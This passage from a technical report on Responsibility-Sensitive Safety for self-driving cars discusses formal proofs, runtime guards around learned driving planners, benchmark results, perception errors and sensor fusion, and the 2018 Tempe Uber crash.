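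The main example is pulling over, an important manoeuvre for a car leaving its ODD. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) sets out the method. Engineers divide the manoeuvre into stages, such as changing to lane 2 and then to lane 3, and work backwards. They determine what must be true before the last stage for it to succeed safely. That condition becomes part of the goal for the stage before, and they repeat the process back to the car's current position. The result is a single condition that the car can check before it begins.

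### A machine-checked model

Strauss and Mitsch went further and checked the proof by computer, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. They described RSS in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In their model, a controller chooses accelerations within the permitted limits, the cars move according to the equations of motion, and the cycle repeats any number of times.

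The proof depends on a condition that, if true before a cycle, is still true afterwards as long as the controller follows RSS. For two cars driving in the same direction, the condition is that the rear car, braking gently, would stop behind the point where the front car would stop if it braked as hard as allowed. The 2017 induction uses safe moments for the same purpose.

Strauss and Mitsch proved that RSS prevents collisions between two cars in one lane, whether they travel in the same direction or towards each other. For oncoming cars they used the same minimum braking rate for both, so their proof does not cover the option of letting the car on the correct side brake more gently. They also proved that the safe distance is the shortest possible, since if the cars start any closer, some behaviour within the limits leads to a collision. A manufacturer that wants its cars to drive closer together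 therefore has to justify different limits.

They left the lateral case for future work. A car can change from moving left to moving right without stopping, so the longitudinal proof does not apply directly to lateral motion. A two-car model would also not include the contradictory instructions to a car between two neighbours, even if a theorem prover checked it.

After proving the general rules, Strauss and Mitsch proved that a particular controller only makes choices that the rules permit. They then translated such controllers into Python with a method that they had also proved correct. The translation proof is for exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers. Strauss and Mitsch suggest calculating with ranges of values to account for the rounding.

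This kind of work takes specialist skill, but it is becoming easier. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) applies the same logic to shields, which are software layers that block unsafe actions by a learning system. Its case studies produced 32 statements to prove. KeYmaera X could prove 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. The paper covers shields in general and does not extend the RSS proof.

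### RSS as a form of guaranteed safe AI

RSS came several years before a broader proposal with much the same structure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system and its surroundings behave. A safety specification states the property the system should have. A verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

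All three have counterparts in RSS. The world model is the equations of motion plus the limits on how road users accelerate, brake and react. The specification is that the car is never responsible for a collision. The verifier is a mathematician who checks the induction, or a theorem prover for the parts that researchers have formalised.

RSS does not fully meet the definition of guaranteed safe AI, which requires a guarantee about the AI system itself. Theorem 1 applies to any car that meets its premises, and nobody has proved that a particular neural network meets them. A learned planner gains the guarantee only if something else, such as a runtime guard, ensures that the car makes the proper response.

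*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a world model that, though not necessarily complete, covers every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. RSS does this by using ranges. Its car-following proof covers every pattern of braking by the front car up to the limit, so it does not need to predict when or how hard that car will brake.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research topics, but warns that the world models this approach needs "remain challenging to construct". RSS can model each road user with a few quantities because it deals only with collisions. A guarantee that hard braking would not hurt passengers would need a model of their bodies and seat belts.

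### From the model to the vehicle

The RSS proof, like every theorem in this field, starts from chosen equations and limits, and it cannot show that they describe the road correctly. A sceptic could accept each step of the induction and still question whether it applies to a car with worn tyres and an ageing computer, driving among unpredictable road users.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a similar argument against relying on simulators, concluding that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving software itself. Suppose a simulator estimates the accident probability of one version of the software to within one in a billion. A new version might, with a probability of one in a hundred million, confuse human drivers with odd behavior and cause a crash. A simulator that does not model that confusion would miss this danger, even though its estimate for the old version was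 accurate.

The argument could also apply to RSS, whose model includes human drivers. RSS has a partial defence because it does not try to predict how they will react. Its worst case already covers a confused driver who brakes suddenly but within the assumed limits, so confusion undermines the proof only if it leads someone to exceed those limits. Researchers can investigate whether drivers stay within them by measuring real traffic.

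Another approach is to improve the model as the system runs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model from experience while building a simplified symbolic version that software can verify. It cites research in which the error between a learned model and its simplified version could be measured. If that worked for driving, engineers could replace some fixed assumptions with ones with a known error. But the proposal is a research vision, and an error measured in familiar traffic may poorly predict the error in a rare emergency.

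Strauss and Mitsch's more immediate reply is to check whether the proof still applies while the car is driving. They use a tool called ModelPlex to derive a monitor from the verified model. The monitor tests whether the model allows the change between two successive states of the cars. If it does, the proof covers the new state too; otherwise, the monitor raises an alarm. Most of the reasoning happens in advance, so the running system only has to put measurements into a formula.

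In simulation, a deliberately faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun the proper response, and the rear car ran into the front car. The monitor had raised the alarm when the controller broke the rule, and switching to the proper response then would have prevented the collision. Monitors can also reveal errors in an unverified model. If two simulated cars collide without an earlier alarm, the model contains an error.

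This turns much of the sceptic's question into something that a car can test many times a second. But an alarm comes only after an assumption has failed, when the proof may no longer guarantee that the car can avoid a collision. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 40.4 m apart, and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed maximum of 8. A monitor could detect this almost at once, but braking at 4 m/s² might no longer be enough for the rear car. If it had accelerated during its response time, it would need to brake at about 4.4 m/s². The car could probably brake that hard, but the proof does not guarantee it.

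A monitor also relies on measurements. If the sensors overestimate the gap by two metres, the monitor compares the wrong gap with the model and may not detect a mismatch.

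## Enforcing the rules on a learned planner

An alarm prevents a collision only if something then takes control of the car. Engineers can't be sure that a learned planner will make the proper response, so they can put a runtime guard between the planner and the controls. This separate software checks each command against the rules and overrides any that break them.

### The simplex architecture

The classic design for such a guard is the simplex architecture, which control engineers described in the 1990s as a way to upgrade control software safely. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* applies it to RSS. It has three parts:

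- The advanced controller drives the car most of the time. It can be a learned planner or any other software, and nobody has to verify it.
- The baseline controller is much simpler and puts safety first. Under RSS it only has to carry out the proper response.
- The decision module is a switch. It leaves the advanced controller in charge while the RSS condition holds and hands over to the baseline controller when the condition is about to fail.

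Suppose a learned planner is driving 45 m behind another car, with both cars at 20 m/s. The safe distance in the running example is 40.4 m, so the switch leaves the planner in control. If the gap shrinks to 40.4 m, the baseline controller takes over and brakes at 4 m/s². It returns control only when the gap exceeds the safe distance by a margin. Without the margin, the planner could immediately close the gap again, and the car would keep switching between the two controllers.

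The proof that this prevents a collision does not depend on how the planner works, so it would hold even for a planner that chose its commands at random. The switch lets the planner drive only while the gap is safe, and the baseline controller takes over from a position that the RSS proof already covers.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures* turns this reasoning into a theorem about any black-box controller. Engineers who use it must show that the car is safe while the switching condition holds, and that the baseline controller can still keep it safe from the moment the condition fails. The switch therefore has to act slightly early, because if the gap were already too short when the baseline controller took over, that controller's proof would not cover the situation.

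The paper's worked example still restricts the planner in one way. It models the car's position across the road in steps of half a lane, and the planner may move only one step at a time, because the switch would have no chance to react if the car jumped a whole lane. Real cars cannot do this, so the restriction is mild, but the proof still relies on the physics of the vehicle even though it ignores the software.

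The paper also backs up one baseline controller with another, in its example of a car that has to pull over. The main fallback follows goal-aware RSS and brings the car to a chosen place on the shoulder, but its proof assumes that the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one changes speed, a more basic fallback applies ordinary RSS and no longer tries to reach the chosen place. The car still avoids hitting anything ahead, provided that the vehicles behind keep their own safe distance.

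The proof for this arrangement shows that the car stays safe throughout, and that it will be at the chosen place if the manoeuvre ends and the other vehicles have kept their speed. It doesn't show that the manoeuvre ends, because control might pass back and forth for ever. The paper offers two remedies. Engineers can limit the number of switches, after which the baseline controller stays in charge, or they can set a minimum time for each of the baseline controller's turns and a deadline after which it keeps control.

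Simulations of the pull-over manoeuvre produced no collisions, and the guarded car reached the shoulder every time the other vehicles did not brake. In one run, another vehicle braked at 3 m/s² for half a second while the guarded car was accelerating to merge. The basic fallback slowed the car, and once the other vehicle stopped braking, the main fallback completed the merge as planned. When the other vehicle braked for two seconds, the original merge was no longer safe, so the car slowed and merged further back.

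The planner in these simulations was a Mazda research prototype, not a neural network. It generates many short paths and picks the one with the best score. The theorem applies to either kind of planner, but the simulations don't show how often a learned planner would trigger the guard. A network trained by imitation might also drive badly just after it regains control, because the guard may have left the car in a position that the training data hardly covered.

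### What the proof needs instead

The switch needs a correct sensing state, since it can only compare the safe distance with the measured gap. It also has to act in time. In the mathematical model, the planner stops at the instant the condition fails. A real guard checks the condition only at intervals, so the time between checks, the calculation and the brakes' delay must all fit within the response time ρ.

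A small increase in response time adds a lot to the safe distance. If the response time in the example were 0.7 seconds instead of 0.5, the safe distance would be 46.7 m. A guard that still used 40.4 m would be more than 6 m short in the worst case.

The guard must also be able to override the planner on every control that the proper response uses, including the brakes and steering, and no later component may soften its braking for comfort. A guard connected only to the brakes could enforce the following distance but not the lateral rules, because a car that cuts in too close has to stop moving sideways.

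### A guard on a trained driving model

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), from the Universidad de Antioquia in Colombia and the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, tested a guard on an end-to-end model. They used TransFuser v6, which learned to drive by imitation and takes in camera, lidar and radar data. They attached the guard to its final output and left all the network's weights unchanged.

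That output consists of two numbers. One runs from full braking (−1) to full throttle (1), and the other sets the steering. Five rules place limits on them:

- The collision rule blocks the throttle, and brakes if necessary, when there is an obstacle on the planned path.
- The speed rule keeps the car within the urban speed limit.
- The red-light rule brings the car to a stop when it can no longer safely continue through the junction.
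- The pedestrian rule makes the car yield early to anyone who is crossing or about to cross.
- The steering rule allows less steering at higher speeds, so that the car does not lose its grip in a turn.

If a command lies outside the limits, the guard replaces it with the nearest command inside them. Each rule limits only one of the two numbers, so in practice the guard cuts back the throttle or the steering, or adds braking. The guard corrects the planner's command, whereas a simplex switch would hand the car to another controller. In principle this suits RSS well, because the proper response is a set of limits on acceleration, and any command within them complies.

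The red-light and pedestrian rules both limit the car to the highest speed from which it could still stop in the distance available. For example, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² and is 20 m from a stop line can stop from 12.6 m/s, so the guard would make it brake if it were going at 15 m/s. If the network's red-light prediction is uncertain, the guard applies a milder limit.

The guard applies RSS most directly in its collision rule. It draws a corridor around the planned path and ignores obstacles outside it, so that the car does not brake for every parked vehicle. It looks for obstacles inside the corridor both by combining the network's camera detections with speeds from the radar and by using the radar alone to find any solid object, including kinds the network was never trained to recognise. The guard then uses the stricter result as the limit.

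Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of rare hazards in the CARLA driving simulator. It has 100 pairs of routes averaging 219 m. Both routes in a pair present the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and layouts like those in the training data and the other changes them. Comparing the two shows how much of a network's skill depends on familiar scenes. The protocol runs each route with three random seeds, giving 300 runs on each kind of scene.

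| Scenes | Measure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Success rate | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Unfamiliar | Driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Unfamiliar | Pedestrian collisions (share of routes) | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Unfamiliar | Collisions with fixed objects (share of routes) | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Unfamiliar | Vehicle collisions (share of routes) | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Unfamiliar | Minimum-speed infractions (share of routes) | 72.3% | 92.0% |
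| Familiar | Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Familiar | Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 |

The guard helped most where the network was weakest. In one case the network accelerated towards an unfamiliar object, and in another it headed for a wall painted to look like open road. The guard stopped the car both times because the obstacles were solid, even though the network did not recognise them.

With the guard, the car drove too slowly at some point on 92% of the unfamiliar routes, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The driving score, which measures progress and deducts for every infraction, barely changed because the extra delays offset the avoided collisions. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should not score a cautious stop on the same scale as a crash.

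That criticism of the score is fair, but it does not explain the worse performance in familiar traffic. On Bench2Drive, a second benchmark whose scenarios the network already handled well, the share of routes completed successfully fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves but took the unguarded scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard. They attribute every difference to the guard, although chance or a different computer set-up could account for some of it. This matters most for small differences, such as the fall in vehicle collisions from about 14 runs in 300 to 10. Chance is much less likely to explain the 32 additional successful runs on unfamiliar scenes.

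### Why collisions remained

Even with the guard, the three collision rates on unfamiliar scenes add up to 14%, compared with 26% without it. These collisions are consistent with Theorem 1, because the guard does not meet the theorem's premises. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues do not trace each remaining collision to a cause, but the design allows collisions in several ways. For example, the guard can act only on the network's own detections and radar data.

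Another is the distance formula. For an obstacle moving in the same direction, the collision rule uses the two stopping distances and the distance covered during the response time. Unlike RSS, it does not allow for acceleration during that time. In the running example, it gives 35 m, compared with 40.4 m under RSS. The guard partly compensates by blocking the throttle whenever an obstacle on the path is not clearly pulling away. The shortfall still matters if the car ahead is pulling away, the guarded car accelerates to follow, and the car ahead then brakes hard.

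For oncoming traffic, by contrast, the formula is stricter than RSS. If both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, the same values give a required distance of 220 m, compared with 131 m under RSS. The longer distance may have contributed to the delays, since a car that needs to use the opposite lane to pass an obstacle would have to wait for a very long gap in oncoming traffic.

The guard also narrows its corridor when the planned path bends around an obstacle for long enough, so that the car can get past instead of waiting behind the obstacle indefinitely. But the planner then determines how closely the car passes. If the planned path passes too close, the obstacle may lie outside the narrower corridor until it is too late to brake. RSS would check the lateral distance separately.

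The guard also does not always brake as hard as the proper response requires. Under the red-light and pedestrian rules, it brakes in proportion to how far the car exceeds the speed from which it could stop. If the guard is set to brake fully when the excess reaches 5 m/s, a car going 1 m/s too fast would get only a fifth of full braking, whereas RSS requires at least a_min,brake as soon as the response time is over.

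The guard can slow the car or limit its steering, but it cannot steer the car out of the way. It therefore cannot carry out a lateral response or the evasive manoeuvres of the fifth RSS rule. In one scenario, the planner chose a path into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car until the run timed out because no permitted command would make progress. Other vehicles may also have caused some of the remaining collisions, and RSS does not promise to prevent such collisions.

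The hazards themselves do not explain the remaining failures. On the same unfamiliar scenes, a rule-based planner that could choose its own path and had the simulator's exact record of every object completed 95.3% of the routes successfully.

### A fallback that can steer

The guard in *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the simplex architecture because a separate controller takes over the car completely. This fallback controller plans a new route around stationary obstacles and sets the speed with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following other traffic. It also takes over when the car is stuck, a situation the KAUST guard cannot resolve.

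Wang and colleagues attached ARGUS to three end-to-end models and tested it in simulation. It raised the driving score by an average of 150.30% and prevented 64.38% of the violations, but about a third still happened.

Unlike RSS, ARGUS decides when to take over by predicting the next three seconds on the assumption that every vehicle keeps its present acceleration and steering. It enlarges the vehicles' predicted outlines to allow for errors. Suppose one car follows another with a gap of 20 m, both travelling at 20 m/s. ARGUS predicts no collision and leaves the planner in charge. RSS requires more than twice that gap, because the car ahead might brake.

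ARGUS therefore interferes less with a planner that follows other vehicles closely, but there is no proof that it will take over early enough. It takes over only after several recent checks have predicted a collision, so that a single bad reading doesn't trigger a needless takeover. An RSS proof would have to include this delay in the response time.

### When the planner brakes too hard

Guards of this kind mostly keep the car from driving into things. But a learned planner could also break Theorem 1's premise about braking limits, for instance by braking too hard for a shadow it mistakes for an obstacle.

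Suppose the guarded car is now in front, and a human driver is following at the safe distance of 40.4 m, with both cars travelling at 20 m/s. If the planner brakes for no reason at 10 m/s² instead of the permitted 8, the car stops in 20 m instead of 25 m, and the driver behind could be 5 m short of room. By braking that hard, the front car breaks an RSS rule and loses the theorem's protection, even though many people would blame the driver behind for a collision.

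The KAUST guard would not prevent this, because its rules set an upper limit on the number that combines throttle and braking, and so always allow full braking. A guard that met all the premises would also need a lower limit to keep the car from braking harder than 8 m/s². In a simplex design, the switch would have to check the planner's braking as well as the gap ahead.

The pull-over proof in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures* avoids the problem by assuming that the vehicles behind always keep a safe distance. That is reasonable if the guarded car stays within its own braking limit, but a car that brakes harder may itself cause the assumption to fail.

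A braking limit also lengthens emergency stops. If a child ran into the road, a car that could brake at 10 m/s² but was limited to 8 m/s² would need 5 m more to stop from 20 m/s. An engineer might want to lift the limit in such an emergency, but someone would then have to decide which emergencies count and trust the sensors to recognise them.

### Training the planner on the rules

Engineers can also build the rules into training, so that the planner learns to follow them. In reinforcement learning, they could reduce the network's reward whenever the gap fell below the RSS safe distance, or block rule-breaking actions during training. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues cite several general methods from 2018 that restrict actions in this way, but none is specific to RSS.

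A network trained with a penalty for violations learns to balance that penalty against other rewards, such as making progress, and may accept a few violations if the progress is worth enough. Blocking unsafe actions avoids this trade-off during training. Engineers can then keep the block in the car as a runtime guard, but if they remove it, the network may not have learned to avoid unsafe actions without it.

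*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) starts from DiffusionDrive, a model that refines a few rough candidate paths into a detailed plan. It adds training penalties for leaving the drivable area, coming too close to other road users and moving jerkily. The closeness penalty uses the same distance at every speed, so it is much cruder than an RSS safe distance.

Sural and Rajkumar also added a check that runs while the car is driving. It makes small changes to the model's preferred path, such as shifting it sideways by less than a metre or changing its speed by 5%, and considers the model's second and third choices. It then selects the safest option, using a map and the network's predictions of where other road users will go.

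They tested the combination on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded real-world traffic. They counted a plan as a catastrophic failure if it hit another road user, left the road or went in the wrong direction. These failures fell from 653 to 340 across 12,146 scenes.

Nearly all of that improvement came from keeping the car on the road. Plans that left the drivable area fell by 294, from 448 to 154, while catastrophic failures of all kinds fell by 313. The extra training and path selection together barely improved collision avoidance, which is the purpose of RSS. The score for it rose only from 98.2 to 98.3.

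*SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) did better at avoiding collisions by making the safety check itself a neural network. For each candidate path, the network estimates the chance of hitting each nearby road user at each moment, and the system chooses a path based partly on these estimates. It had 61 collisions in the same number of NAVSIM scenes, and its collision-avoidance score was 99.5.

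An engineer can read which road user the network rates as a danger and when, which is more than most end-to-end models offer. But the estimates are learned, so nobody can prove that they will be right in a scene unlike the training data. On this benchmark, a learned check without a proof avoided collisions better than DriveSafer's hand-written safety measures. Neither study tested an RSS guard, so the results are little evidence of how either approach would compare with one.

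Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two of the inventors of RSS, doubt that training alone will be enough. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), they observe that end-to-end systems often need orders of magnitude more data for marginal improvements. In a companion essay, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), they argue that adding data and computing power is "too slow" a way to reach very low error rates in rare, dangerous situations. They run Mobileye, which sells the alternative, but the hundreds of failures that remained in DriveSafer are consistent with their view.

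Training and runtime enforcement work well together. A planner that has learned to keep a safe distance will trigger the guard less often, which would reduce the delays seen in the KAUST study. The proof depends only on the guard, so engineers can retrain the planner without redoing the proof. They would still need to check whether the new version drives well with the guard in place.

### How Mobileye and NVIDIA describe their systems

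In September 2026, Mobileye (2026) described RSS as foundational to the safety architecture of its vehicles and said that it helps keep their decisions within "verifiable safety boundaries". In the company's overall design, which it calls "Compound AI", separate components handle separate tasks and the system coordinates their outputs, instead of one large network doing everything.

This design still relies heavily on learning. Mobileye's *Driving the physical AI evolution* lists a learned driving policy and mathematical safety models as parts of the same system. According to Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025), RSS supplies basic safety principles "that don't need to be learned".

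Mobileye also describes its approach to safety as "independent, verifiable layers with authority over the AI". This is very close to the simplex design's requirement for a guard that is separate from the planner and can overrule it. But Mobileye's descriptions give only principles and do not specify what takes over when a rule fails, how quickly this happens or which measurements the safety layer uses.

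According to the trade press article *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (TechTime, 2026), a fast layer handles steering, braking and immediate safety dozens of times per second, while a slower one reasons about the context. If Mobileye's RSS checks run as often as the fast layer, waiting for the next check would take only a small part of a half-second response time.

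NVIDIA is also moving towards learned planning. In January 2026 it launched Alpamayo, an open model designed as the planning and decision-making layer of future driving systems (Schweiger, 2026, *NVIDIA's Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye*). In its safety report, NVIDIA promotes end-to-end driving but recommends adding guardrails and good uncertainty estimates to generative AI systems. Its safety system, Halos, includes an "advanced algorithmic safety layer" alongside the company's automotive hardware and software.

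That phrase could describe either a rule-based check, such as Safety Force Field, or a learned one. NVIDIA is also exploring using learned predictions to decide which unusual events require fail-safe behaviour and which the car can ignore. If a learned prediction decided when the fallback took over, the switch would be a neural network, and a proof of the whole system would have to cover that network too.

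## Errors in learned perception

A guard that applies RSS relies on the sensing state, which is the perception system's description of lanes, objects, positions and speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also include barriers, traffic lights, cones, police activity, anything that blocks the view, and stray objects such as a mattress that has fallen from a truck. In current cars, neural networks produce much of this description from camera, radar and lidar data. If the description is wrong, the guard's calculations will be wrong too, even though its formula is correct. IEEE 2846, the standard on the assumptions behind models like RSS, does not cover perception errors, so manufacturers have to deal with them separately.

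### What each kind of error does to the rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four kinds of sensing error: missing an object, reporting a "ghost" that is not there, measuring a position or speed wrongly, and misreading an object's meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light.

Wrong measurements are the most common perception errors. In the running example, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the safe distance is 40.4 m. If perception overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the formula uses a stopping distance of 30.25 m for that car instead of 25 m. The computed safe distance falls to 35.1 m, and the guard lets the planner close the gap to that distance.

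If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops about 60 m ahead of where the rear car was when the braking began. In the worst case that RSS allows, the rear car accelerates for half a second, then brakes at 4 m/s², and needs 65.4 m to stop. It hits the stopped car at about 6.5 m/s (23 km/h), even though it obeyed the rule as computed throughout. The same error has a larger effect at higher speeds. Each 1 m/s of overestimate shortens the safe distance by about 2.6 m at 20 m/s and about 3.8 m at 30 m/s.

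Errors in sideways position can matter even when they are small compared with the distance to the object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stationary vehicle 150 m ahead. The car must immediately start braking at 3 m/s² if the vehicle is in the car's lane, but can carry on if the vehicle is at the roadside, 5 m to the side. An error of little more than 3% of the distance could therefore cause the car to brake needlessly or fail to brake, which is another reason to measure sideways position in lane widths.

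They consider a 10% error in distance along the road achievable, which is 15 m at a range of 150 m. That is still a large error for RSS. With the example's values, a car travelling at 30 m/s must respond to a stationary vehicle when it is 135 m ahead. If perception consistently overestimated the distance by 10%, the guard would not respond until the vehicle was 123 m ahead, which is 12 m too late.

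RSS computes a safe distance for each road user in the sensing state, so a pedestrian whom the perception system misses places no limit on the planner.

When the perception system reports an object that does not exist, known as a ghost, the RSS guard brakes unnecessarily. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this dangerous when the car is travelling fast, brakes hard and has another car behind it. Keeping within the braking limit of 8 m/s² protects only following drivers who keep the RSS distance. A persistent ghost could also prevent a stopped car from moving, because the proper response forbids it to move off while the gap is unsafe.

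A car that misinterprets what it detects can apply the wrong rule. If it reads a red light as green, it assumes crossing traffic must give way. If it mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, it may assume the wrong limits on how quickly that person can change direction.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that ordinary measurement errors will seldom be dangerous, because a car driven for comfort stays well outside the safe distance. This argument is reasonable for a planner designed to leave that margin, but less reassuring for a guard around a learned planner, because the guard is needed most when the planner has already used up the margin.

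### Fusing independent sensing systems

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduce the four errors to two outcomes that matter for safety. A safety-critical miss occurs when the sensing system classifies a dangerous situation as safe, and a safety-critical ghost occurs when it classifies a safe situation as dangerous. They want the probability of an accident from such mistakes to be about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing this directly would take more than 10⁹ hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

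Perception is easier to test than planning. The way a car drives only slightly affects what its sensors pick up, so engineers can test new versions of the perception software on old recordings. A new planner changes how other drivers react, so engineers have to test it on the road again.

To reduce the amount of data, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three sensing subsystems that different engineers build on different technologies. Each one classifies the situation as dangerous or not, and the car uses the majority result. That result is wrong only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of mistake at the same time.

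The calculation requires their failures to be roughly independent. If r₁ and r₂ are the events that two subsystems fail, the exact condition is:

P[r₁ ∧ r₂] ≤ c · P[r₁] · P[r₂]

The left side is the probability that both subsystems fail. If c is 1, they fail together no more often than they would by chance. The condition must hold for every pair of subsystems, separately for misses and for ghosts.

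Suppose each subsystem has a probability of at most p of a miss and at most p of a ghost. There are three pairs of subsystems, so the probability that the vote produces a miss is at most 3cp². The same limit applies to ghosts, so the combined probability is at most 6cp². If p is 10⁻⁵ per hour and c is 1, this limit is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the target. Engineers would have to test each subsystem on only about 10⁵ hours of recordings, roughly the time 330 American drivers spend driving in a year.

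The figure of 10⁵ hours is an order of magnitude. A subsystem that fails once in 10⁵ hours on average has a 37% chance of running that long without a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than this, engineers would need about three times as much data with no failures. They would also need a reliable record of what was on the road, or they could overlook an object the subsystem missed in the recordings.

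Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their case for independence on the physics of the sensors. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but rarely affect cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but cameras are likely to miss objects, whereas lidar may report ghosts when its light reflects off particles in the air. Because the independence condition treats misses and ghosts separately, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect it to hold approximately even in such weather.

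### What shared failures do to the argument

A common-cause failure is one fault or condition that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Two subsystems that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would fail together at 10⁻¹⁰ per hour if their failures were independent. If even 1% of their failures have a shared cause, the joint rate rises to about 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is a thousand times higher and a hundred times the target of 10⁻⁹.

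The bound stays below 10⁻⁹ only if c is at most about 1.7, which means the subsystems can share no more than one failure in 60,000. In 10⁵ hours of recordings, each subsystem would fail about once, which is too few failures to determine whether they share one in a hundred. Determining that would take around 10⁷ hours, and confirming that c is low enough would take billions of hours. The fusion argument therefore saves data only if engineers can establish independence in some other way.

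Weather alone can make failures dependent. Suppose two subsystems fail independently of each other within any given type of weather, but both fail 100 times as often in fog, and 1% of driving hours are foggy. Over all hours, they fail together about 25 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, so c is about 25. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a subsystem affected by fog will flag high speeds as dangerous, so the car will slow down and an unnecessary emergency stop will do little harm. This is a reasonable answer for ghosts (detections of objects that aren't there), but for misses (failures to detect real objects) it depends on the subsystem detecting that its view is poor.

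Camera and lidar subsystems that use neural networks can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the physics of their sensors. If engineers train both networks on recordings from the same cities, both may fail to recognise a type of vehicle that is common only elsewhere. A shared map could also cause joint errors. In Mobileye's 2017 design, the map helps convert the positions of objects in the camera image into positions on the road. If the other subsystems used the same map to assign objects to lanes, an outdated lane layout could cause all of them to place objects in the wrong lane.

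A guard that uses detections from the network it checks is hardly independent of that network. This is partly true of the KAUST guard (Patiño Idarraga et al.), which gets its scene data from the same network run that produces the driving command. If the network misses a pedestrian, the planner may not brake, and the guard may have no pedestrian to apply a rule to. For such misses, the combined failure rate stays near 10⁻⁵ instead of falling to 10⁻¹⁰.

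The guard's separate radar check offers some protection, but it too depends on the network's planned path. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections are safe only if perception reports the hazard correctly.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 20 m/s with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system recorded.

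| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
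| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and usually predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

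RSS would not have helped much given what the system perceived. With the example's values, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 65.4 m to stop, and the SUV was still 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. An RSS guard that had Herzberg's true position and movement would have had room to stop the car. But the lateral distance could look safe if she appeared to be a stationary object or one driving along the next lane. The system first placed her partly in the SUV's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 30 m away. If the car had then braked at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay, it would still have reached the point of impact at about 15 m/s.

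The SUV had lidar, radar and cameras, but using different kinds of sensors did not prevent the error. The software fused their data into one classification and one predicted path. A majority vote of the kind Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose would have required three separate judgements of whether the situation was dangerous. All three could still have been wrong in the same way if they had been based on the same rule for predicting movement.

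Uber's system also suppressed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to act. Uber told investigators that it included this delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. If braking within the system's limits still could not prevent a collision after that second, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually. A guard with such a delay would need a response time of more than one second, not the half-second in the example.

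The car had an independent safeguard, Volvo's own emergency braking system, but it was switched off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history after reclassifying it. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

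### Testing perception against the rules

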